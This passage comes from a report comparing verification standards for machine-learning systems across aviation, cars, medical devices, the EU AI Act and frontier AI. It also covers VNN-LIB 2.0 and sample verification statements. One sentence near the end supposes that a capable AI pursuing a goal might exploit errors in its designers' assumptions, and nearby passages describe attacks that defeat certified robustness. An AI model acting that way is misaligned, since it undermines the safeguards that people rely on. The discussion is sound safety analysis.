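A proof of local robustness would therefore count as evidence of stability under this scheme. Developers then implement the model by conventional methods and show that the implementation keeps the properties of the trained model, including its robustness on the target hardware. This last step matters for the problems in the section on rounding, because someone who proves a property of a 32-bit network and then installs an 8-bit version would have to show that the 8-bit version still has the property. The outline did not specify how to show this, and the final text may differ.

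Cofer suggested starting with two groups of systems. If a failure would have only minor consequences, he thought ordinary testing of inputs and outputs might be enough, with some added information about the data and the design. If a failure could be catastrophic, he would limit networks to a small number of sensor readings with known ranges and require evidence that they contain no unintended behaviour. Formal methods or very dense testing could provide that evidence. For example, if a network has three inputs that each take 1,000 values, a computer that runs a million cases a second can test all one billion combinations in about 17 minutes. Networks that interpret camera images would not yet qualify, because they have far too many inputs.

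Gathering this evidence can reveal real faults. Cofer and two colleagues used Marabou to examine a collision-avoidance network from Boeing. They confirmed that the aircraft always turned away from another flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away, but found that it failed to turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the specified minimum distance.

Another option is to put a conventional safeguard around the network. In a demonstration that Cofer describes, a monitor predicted the aircraft's path under a neural planner and under a simpler backup planner, then chose between them. One test used an intentionally defective network. This kind of run-time assurance shifts most of the verification from the network to the monitor and the backup, which are easier to specify. The approach works only if the monitor detects the danger in time.

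EASA's 283-page concept paper for machine learning is non-binding guidance for systems that assist people or work in a team with them. It contains one of the few explicit requests for an error bound in any of these documents. EASA asks applicants to provide quantifiable generalisation bounds, meaning limits on how much worse a model can do on new inputs than on the data used to develop it, and to check the bounds on test data. It also asks them to examine how any conversion of the model after training affects its behaviour.

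The paper lets the applicant choose the size of the bound. A bound based on training data alone may be as loose as the PAC-Bayes bounds. EASA commissioned a research project, MLEAP, on the representativeness of data, guarantees of generalisation, and robustness. EASA intends to use the results in its rules and in its work with EUROCAE.

The rules are still proposals. EASA published a first set of detailed specifications on November 10, 2025, along with guidance and acceptable means of compliance, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). An acceptable means of compliance is one recognised way to satisfy a rule, and a company may propose another. EASA presents the package as its response to the AI Act, whose requirements reach aviation mostly through the industry's own regulations. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that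 a second proposal was due in 2026 to apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that EASA was still moving toward such requirements in September 2026.

In a 2026 paper for a meeting of aviation authorities, EASA summarised the evidence it expects from applicants to show that a system performs its function safely and reliably within its declared operational domain. The evidence includes requirements, verification and validation, robustness testing, control over changes to the system, monitoring in use, and a clear link to the aircraft's safety assessment. Aircraft safety assessments already limit the rate of catastrophic failures, so this link could eventually lead to a numerical limit on the network's failure rate, though no feasible test could directly confirm a rate that low.

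### Cars and the AI Act

The main document for road vehicles is ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a preliminary document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard. This one extends ISO 26262, which covers faults in a car's electronics, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise even when nothing is broken, such as a camera missing a pedestrian in low sun. Developers derive safety requirements for the AI component from those for the vehicle, set requirements for the data, and assemble an assurance argument, a structured case that the remaining risk is acceptable. The argument can include both proofs and test results. The document does not prescribe error rates for tasks such as recognising pedestrians.

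The AI Act is binding law. Article 15 requires high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and education, to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. Their instructions for use must state the accuracy and how the provider measured it. Article 9 requires providers to test these systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have set beforehand and that suit the system's purpose. Setting the threshold before the test is good statistical practice because it stops a provider from choosing whatever figure the model happened to reach. The Act doesn't specify the thresholds or how much statistical confidence the test must provide.

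Harmonised standards are supposed to fill in such details. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write them at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal lists a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. An international standard such as ISO/IEC 24029-2 does not automatically have this status. ISO/IEC 24029-2 may still become important in Europe, because it was developed in cooperation with the European committee on AI, and the planned framework for trustworthy AI is expected to refer to the 24029 series for robustness.

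The standards have taken longer than planned. Most of the high-risk requirements would have applied from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, largely because the standards weren't ready. Under its proposal, they would apply by December 2027 at the latest for most stand-alone systems and by August 2028 for AI built into products that already have safety rules. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the EU Council gave its final approval to a revised law in June 2026. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, a commentary by the policy researcher Philip Haynes, describes the law as the first major revision to the Act's implementation and confirms that it delays some requirements.

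### Evidence in the simulation tradition

Simulation engineers also had to decide how much evidence is enough. ASME's V&V 40 standard of 2018, which covers computational models of medical devices, makes the answer depend on the decision. Its users start with the question they want to answer and the model's context of use, which is the exact part the model will play in answering it. They then judge the model risk by how much the decision relies on the model compared with other evidence and how bad the consequences of a wrong decision would be.

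Morrison and colleagues illustrated this in 2019 with a simulation of the damage a pump does to blood cells. Surgeons might use the pump for a few hours during a heart operation, or to support a failing heart for much longer. The same simulation can serve both uses, but it needs stronger evidence for the longer one because a wrong prediction could do more harm. If the manufacturer also tests the pump with blood in a laboratory, the decision relies less on the simulation and the model risk falls.

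Once users know the risk, they set a goal for each of 13 credibility factors, including software quality, discretisation error and how closely the validation experiments match the context of use. The standard gives examples of increasing rigour for each factor. For checking the numerical code, they run roughly as follows:

| Rigour | Evidence |
|---|---|
| None | No check of the numerical code |
| Low | Comparison with a benchmark result from another verified program |
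| Medium | Comparison with an exact solution, with an error that shrinks on finer grids |
| High | In addition, an observed order of accuracy that matches the theoretical one |

V&V 40 thus has no universal error limit either, but it does give a reason for the amount of work, and an outsider can question that reason. The standard is hard to apply to most neural networks because they have no theoretical order of accuracy, so their developers cannot provide the evidence in the last row, however serious the decision. They would need another kind of strong evidence, such as a proof over all permitted inputs or a rigorous check of each answer. An ASME subcommittee, VVUQ 70, is working on procedures for machine learning models of physical and industrial processes.

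The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has adopted the risk-based approach. Its 2023 guidance on simulations in applications for medical devices is similar to V&V 40, but excludes models that consist only of machine learning. In January 2025 the agency published separate draft guidance on AI models that support decisions about drugs. The draft sets out seven steps, from defining the question and the context of use to deciding whether the model is adequate. It bases model risk on the same two factors as V&V 40.

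In one example from the FDA document, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a company wants to use a model to decide which patients can go home after a dose instead of staying in hospital for observation. The decision depends only on the model, and a mistake could kill someone, so the model risk is high. In the other example, a model checks from images whether vials contain the right volume of a drug. An error could also be serious, but the manufacturer independently measures a sample of vials from each batch, so the risk is medium. For each model, the FDA wants a plan for establishing credibility that covers the data, the training, the performance measures and their uncertainty. The document, which is nonbinding, encourages companies to discuss the plan with the agency early. The acceptable error is decided case by case in that discussion.

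### Frontier models

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with systemic risk, to evaluate them using standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art, and to carry out and document adversarial testing. The article does not set a result that a model must achieve.

California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 1, 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

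An auditor can establish whether a company ran the tests it promised and reported them honestly. Without an outside criterion, it is harder for the auditor to judge whether the tests were strong enough. If a company's framework says only that it will "evaluate" a model for a dangerous ability, either 20 test questions or 20,000 might fulfil the promise.

The federal government may supply part of what is missing. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. It also gives a deadline of January 31, 2027 for minimum standards on internal controls. These measures implement a voluntary accord the companies signed with the White House in September. Internal controls are usually procedures, such as rules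 on who may approve a release and who checks the records, so the standards could well be issued on time without including any technical test of a model.

### The requirements compared

In the table, "developer's choice" means that the document calls for a target or threshold without giving its value.

| Document | Status in December 2026 | Specification required? | Error bound required? | Deployed arithmetic covered? |
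|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Voluntary standard | Yes | Developer's choice | Not in its criteria |
| ForMuLA | Research report | No, but uses several | No | Not in EASA's summary |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | Voluntary specification | Test requirements based on risk | No general limit | No specific criterion |
| ISO/IEC 42119-3 | At approval stage in February | Guidance only | No general limit | No specific criterion |
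| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary guidance | Performance criteria | Developer's choice | Only as part of deployment conditions |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft | Yes, in the 2023 outline | Not in the outline | Partly, through checks on target hardware |
| EASA concept paper | Nonbinding guidance | Yes | Yes, at the developer's choice | Partly, through checks on converted models |
| EASA's AI specifications | Proposal | Yes, within a declared domain | No general limit | No specific criterion |
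| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary specification | Yes | Developer's choice | No specific criterion |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Binding, with some duties delayed | Metrics set before testing | Developer's choice | No |
| ASME V&V 40 | Voluntary standard | Question and context of use | Depends on the risk | Numerical error in general |
| FDA draft on AI for drugs | Draft of January 2025, nonbinding | Question and context of use | Depends on the risk | No specific criterion |
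| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from 2028 | No technical one | No | No |
| White House minimum standards | Due by January 31, 2027 | Not yet known | Not yet known | Not yet known |

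## What a verification standard for machine learning would need

Most of the documents compared above let developers decide what to prove, which version of a model to prove it for, and which hardware the proof covers. Computer arithmetic was once in a similar state, and two standards show what it took to improve it.

### Two precedents from computer arithmetic

In the 1970s, different makes of computer could give different answers to the same calculation. Some machines dropped digits from the smaller number before subtracting. A three-digit machine that did this would compute 10.1 − 9.93 as 10.1 − 9.9 = 0.2, although the exact answer, 0.17, fits in three digits. Hough (2019), in *The IEEE Standard 754*, recalls that programs meant to run on several systems were often much more complicated than programs for one.

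A working group of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) began meeting in 1977 and published IEEE 754 in 1985. The standard requires each basic operation to return the exact result, correctly rounded. The bound |δ| ≤ *u* from the section on rounding error follows from this rule, so an analyst can derive an error bound once and use it on every conforming machine.

Hardware makers adopted IEEE 754 quickly, as Goldberg's *What Every Computer Scientist Should Know About Floating-Point Arithmetic* (1991) notes, but software took longer. The standard did not settle how a programming language should turn a formula into operations, including the order of a long sum. The C language gained substantial support for the standard only in 1999. The 2019 revision added, as a recommendation only, operations that return the exact result of an addition in two parts. Programmers can use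 these operations to get the same total in any order.

IEEE 754 also has no formats smaller than 16 bits, although machine learning chips use such formats. In February 2023, IEEE authorised P3109, a project on formats for machine learning. *Novel Aspects of IEEE SA P3109 Arithmetic Formats for Machine Learning* (Fitzgibbon, Wintersteiger and Sarnoff, 2026) describes a family of formats that differ in width, in precision, and in whether they include negative numbers and infinities. IEEE's *Interim Report on Binary Floating-point Formats for Machine Learning* (2026) was still a draft in June.

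Interval arithmetic needed a standard because researchers still had no common definitions by 2008, which made results hard to compare (Revol 2019, *The MPFI Library*). They disagreed, for example, about whether the empty set counts as an interval. IEEE 1788, approved in 2015, supplied common definitions and required every operation to satisfy Moore's containment rule.

It also requires a tag, called a decoration, that records whether each step was defined and continuous. Revol shows why with the function √*x* − 2 on the interval [−4, 9]. A program that ignores the negative inputs gets [−2, 1], which lies inside [−4, 9]. The argument behind the interval Newton test then seems to prove that √*x* − 2 = *x* has a solution, but it has none. The user can see from the decoration that the square root was undefined on part of the interval, so the argument does not apply.

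Few programmers adopted IEEE 1788. According to IEEE (2015), it requires no hardware support and defines no functions for any programming language. By 2019, Revol could name only one compliant library that was both public and still maintained. Another no longer compiled with recent software. IEEE's *1788.1-2017 Approval Notification* states that a standard becomes inactive if nobody completes a revision within ten years. IEEE 1788 became inactive under this rule on March 26, 2026. A simplified version from 2017 remains active.

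Demand probably explains much of the difference. Intel was planning floating-point products when work on IEEE 754 began and paid for some of the early design, whereas interval arithmetic had no comparable backer.

### VNN-LIB 2.0

The closest equivalent for neural networks is VNN-LIB, the verification competition's query language. Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced the current version on December 14, 2025. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, identify four defects in version 1.0 (this is Ann Roy, not the simulation engineer cited earlier):

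| Defect in version 1.0 | Consequence | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No formal grammar | Tools accepted incompatible variants of the language | A formal grammar and shared software for reading it |
| Only one network, with one input and one output | Users merged networks before comparing them, so they verified a file that nobody deployed | Several networks, inputs and outputs, and access to hidden layers |
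| No number types | A tool could treat a 32-bit network as a formula over the real numbers without the user's consent | A declared type for every variable |
| No formal meaning | Nobody could prove that a tool had answered the question asked | A mathematical definition of every question |

The types are strict, so a user cannot, for example, compare a 16-bit number with a 32-bit one. Many verifiers work only with real numbers, so the language also has a type called "real". By choosing it, the user permits the tool to ignore rounding and accepts that the answer may be wrong for the program that runs. The choice puts that assumption on record, though it doesn't make the proof any stronger.

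Defining what a question means was harder, because the network is in a separate file, normally in the ONNX format. ONNX keeps changing and has no formal semantics, meaning no complete mathematical definition of what each file computes. Ann Roy and colleagues therefore define VNN-LIB in terms of an abstract interface that they call a network theory. To use the language with a particular version of ONNX, someone has to define the available number types, the rules for a valid model, a test of whether two models have the same structure, and the function that each model computes. Those definitions determine what a question means. It asks whether some input satisfies all the stated conditions, and such an input is normally a counterexample.

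Ann Roy's team wrote all these definitions in Agda, a proof assistant, which checked that they fit together. This check covers the language but not the verifiers that use it.

There is still no definition of the function that each ONNX model computes in floating-point arithmetic. A definition would have to fix the order of the additions or allow a range of results.

The SONNX working group, formed in 2024, is developing a version of ONNX for safety-related uses. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) describes the aim as refining the formal meaning of ONNX's operators. Jenn's 2026 conference talk, *SONNX*, discusses why ONNX falls short for certification. As of 2026, the group had not announced a release date. An offshoot, *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, applies formal verification to a small set of operators.

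Adoption of VNN-LIB 2.0 has been quick. Ladner and colleagues report that all 24 benchmarks in the main track of the 2026 competition came with a version 2.0 specification, and four of the six in the smaller track came only in that form. Most tools could read most of the files, and fell back on version 1.0 when a file contained something they didn't support. The organisers want to use only version 2.0 in 2027. Shared software makes adoption easier because developers don't have to write their own. VNN-LIB also has a public database for recording which features each verifier supports. But this is a small research community whose main competition chose the format, so its quick adoption is weak evidence of how fast industry would follow.

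### What a verification statement should contain

A VNN-LIB file specifies only the property to be checked. By design, it does not identify a particular model, so users can reuse it after exporting the network again. A customer or regulator would need a fuller statement, and the failures described so far suggest what it should include.

A verification standard should start by requiring a written specification and the set of inputs it covers, in physical units. Gaps in that set are easy to miss. One property that Katz and colleagues checked for the ACAS Xu networks concerns another aircraft coming almost straight at the drone, and covers relative headings from 3.10 radians to π, or about 177.6° to 180°. An aircraft at −179° is also approaching almost head-on, but it lies outside this range because angles wrap around at 180°. A proof of the property therefore covers only one side of head-on.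 Physical units are needed because the networks receive rescaled inputs, in which a distance of 1,500 feet becomes about −0.3035, and an error in the scaling would give a valid proof about the wrong distances.

The statement also has to identify the exact model file and the deployment environment. A cryptographic fingerprint identifies the file, because changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. The environment includes the processor, software versions, number format and batch size. It can change a model's accuracy even when the weights stay the same, as it did for Szász and colleagues' altered classifier.

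An error budget would then list how far the deployed system can depart from the calculation in the proof. It should include rounding, as Murray's false certificates show, as well as sampling and approximation, such as replacing a drone's equations of motion with a second network. Errors in the same output add up, and so do the chances that probabilistic claims fail. If a statement relies on 20 such claims, each with a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 2%.

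Readers also need evidence they can check, and need to know what kind it is. SobolBox, an entrant in the 2026 competition, evaluates a network at many points, searches for its largest and smallest outputs, and reports that a property holds if these meet the specification. The search can miss the true extremes, so its developers describe such results as "high-confidence but unsound". Ladner and colleagues nevertheless count 204 of them alongside the proofs from sound verifiers. A standard could reserve the word "proved" for results with a certificate that an independent program has checked. For other results, it could require the data, settings and software needed to repeat the work.

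The verifying tool needs its own acceptance tests. *SoundnessBench* (2024) contains 206 questions about networks trained to have violations that ordinary attacks would miss. A tool that reports a proof that no violation exists in any of these cases must be wrong. The tests exposed bugs in three established verifiers, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou. Passing them would not prove that a verifier is sound. Developers could also tune a tool to a fixed set of tests, so new ones would need to be added regularly.

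Finally, the statement needs rules for unexpected inputs and for later changes. A network returns an answer even for inputs far outside the range in the specification, so another part of the system must detect them and take over. Any change to the weights or the environment should suspend the statement until someone repeats the check. VNN-LIB 2.0 could make this easier, because it allows a single query to cover both an old network and its retrained or compressed replacement. Suppose a verifier proves that no score differs by more than 0.01 between the two. If the original proof showed that one score always exceeds another by more than 0.02, the same order must hold in the new network.

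### A statement for a collision-avoidance network

The following statement uses the head-on property for one of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. The rounding bound and sensor error are invented for illustration.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requirement | "Clear of conflict" never has the lowest score, so the system never chooses it |
| Input domain | The other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians (3.4°) of straight ahead, with a relative heading of 177.6° to 180°. The drone flies at 980 to 1,200 feet per second and the other aircraft at 960 to 1,200 |
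| Model | Fingerprint of the ONNX file |
| Environment | ONNX Runtime 1.26.0 on a named processor, 32-bit arithmetic, one input at a time |
| Rounding error | At most 0.00001 in each score. The proof must therefore show that some other score is lower by more than 0.00002 |
| Approximation error | None, because the verifier examines the weights that run |
| Sensor error | Up to 50 feet in distance and none in the other readings. The statement therefore covers true distances of 1,550 to 1,750 feet |
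| Sampling error | None |
| Evidence | A proof certificate accepted by an independent checker |
| Tool tests | The verifier's version, and its results on a published set of questions with known answers |
| Inputs outside the domain | No claim. A backup system takes over if any reading is outside the network's design range |
| Changes | Any change to the file or environment cancels the statement |

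Current verifiers usually settle the mathematical question in seconds, but the rounding bound would take more work. A value passing through this network is rounded at most 6 + 6 × 51 = 312 times, because each unit adds up six terms in the first layer and 51 in each of the six later layers. In 32-bit arithmetic, this rounding changes each path's contribution to a score by at most about 0.002%. The relative error in the score itself can be larger, depending on the weights, because large positive and negative contributions may nearly cancel.

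The statement is also narrow. It guarantees that the system will tell the drone to turn, but not that the turn will be in the right direction or avoid the other aircraft. A complete safety case would need many such statements, plus an argument about how the drone and the other aircraft move after each instruction.

### A statement for a large language model

Suppose a developer wants to state that a language model never gives useful help with making a nerve agent.

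| Item | Best available entry | Can it be completed? |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | No mathematical definition of "useful help" | **No** |
| Input domain | Every prompt of up to 100,000 tokens | Yes |
| Model | Fingerprints of the weights, the standing instructions and any filters | Yes |
| Environment | Chips, software and settings for choosing tokens, though batch sizes vary with demand | Partly |
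| Rounding error | No useful bound for the whole model | **No** |
| Approximation error | Error rate of the program or people who judge the answers | Partly, by measurement |
| Sampling error | With no failures in 3,000 random prompts, a failure rate below 0.1% at 95% confidence | Only for prompts from the same source |
| Evidence | Test records that others can reproduce, but no proof | Partly |
| Tool tests | Comparison of the judge's verdicts with those of chemists | Partly |
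| Inputs outside the domain | The system rejects longer prompts | Yes |
| Changes | Repeat all the tests | Yes |

The input domain is easy to specify but too large to search exhaustively. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500,000 prompts of the maximum length. A proof would have to handle them in large groups, as verifiers do with sign patterns, and no existing method can do this for a model of this size.

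A faster verifier would still need a requirement to check. The developer could replace the requirement that answers not be dangerous with a formal one, for instance that a fixed classifier gives every answer a danger score below 0.5. But the classifier is another learned model and can score answers wrongly. The proof would cover only the scores, so whether the answers meet the original requirement would depend on the classifier's accuracy.

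Requirements about what the model's software can do are much easier to state. Suppose an AI agent may send email only to addresses on a list. A short conventional program between the model and the mail server can enforce this, and engineers can verify the program without analysing the model. The rule holds whatever the model writes, but it doesn't prevent the agent from sending a harmful message to someone on the list.

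### Can the important properties be specified?

Sanjit Seshia, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry argue in *Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that engineers should first specify the whole system, then work out what the learned part must do. In one of their examples, a car brakes automatically when a neural network detects an obstacle. Engineers can require that the car not hit anything without defining a pedestrian in pixels.

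Such a requirement can be translated into one for the network with a simple calculation. A car travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 8 metres per second squared needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. If the system takes half a second to react, the car travels another 10 metres. The network therefore has to detect a stationary obstacle from at least 35 metres away, and mistakes about more distant objects matter less.

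David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Seshia, extend the idea to advanced AI in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their framework has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that others can check. The guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm. On this view, few properties can be proved today because little work has gone into specifications and tools. The speed-up on ACAS Xu since 2017 and the ability of language models to write proofs give the argument some support.

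Critics reply that the difficulty has only moved to describing the network's possible inputs. To prove that the braking network detects every obstacle within 35 metres, someone has to specify every image a camera could produce of an obstacle in that range, in any weather and whatever a pedestrian is wearing. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs are about symbols, not the world, and that most serious threats from AI involve systems too complex to model well enough for a strong guarantee. He adds that a proof about a physical system holds only while its premises remain true, so people would have to keep inspecting the hardware and its surroundings.

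Supporters can answer that all engineering relies on models. A bridge designer also proves things about an idealised bridge, makes conservative assumptions and checks them against measurements. This is a good answer where the model has a long record of successful predictions, as with the motion of aircraft. It is weaker for a system that might persuade people or write software, because nobody has a comparable model of its effects. An attacker will also look for errors in the designers' assumptions, and a capable AI pursuing a goal might exploit one.

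Critics also argue that certified robustness itself can mislead. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues altered images so that people saw a different class, but kept the changes within the distance over which a classifier provably kept its label, so a correct proof guaranteed a wrong answer. The same year, Amin Ghiasi, Ali Shafahi and Tom Goldstein made larger but inconspicuous changes that led classifiers to give wrong labels with strong certificates. Andrew Cullen and colleagues argued in 2025 that certified robustness does not yet imply security, partly because users may expect more from a "guarantee" than it provides. A certificate also can't show whether an attacker has already altered the image it describes.

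The best defence of certificates is that each of these proofs established exactly what its specification required. Tramèr's examples show that the chosen distance was too large for some images. Researchers can discover this by asking people to look at altered images before choosing a distance. A statement like the one for the collision-avoidance network would specify the permitted changes instead of calling the classifier "robust". That would prevent some misunderstandings, but it would not help a buyer who needs protection against fog, a new camera angle or a sticker on a road sign, unless someone can specify those changes too.

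Language models can help by translating a requirement from English into formal notation, but people still have to judge whether the notation expresses what they meant. For the head-on property, they would have to notice, among other things, that −179° and 180° are almost the same direction.
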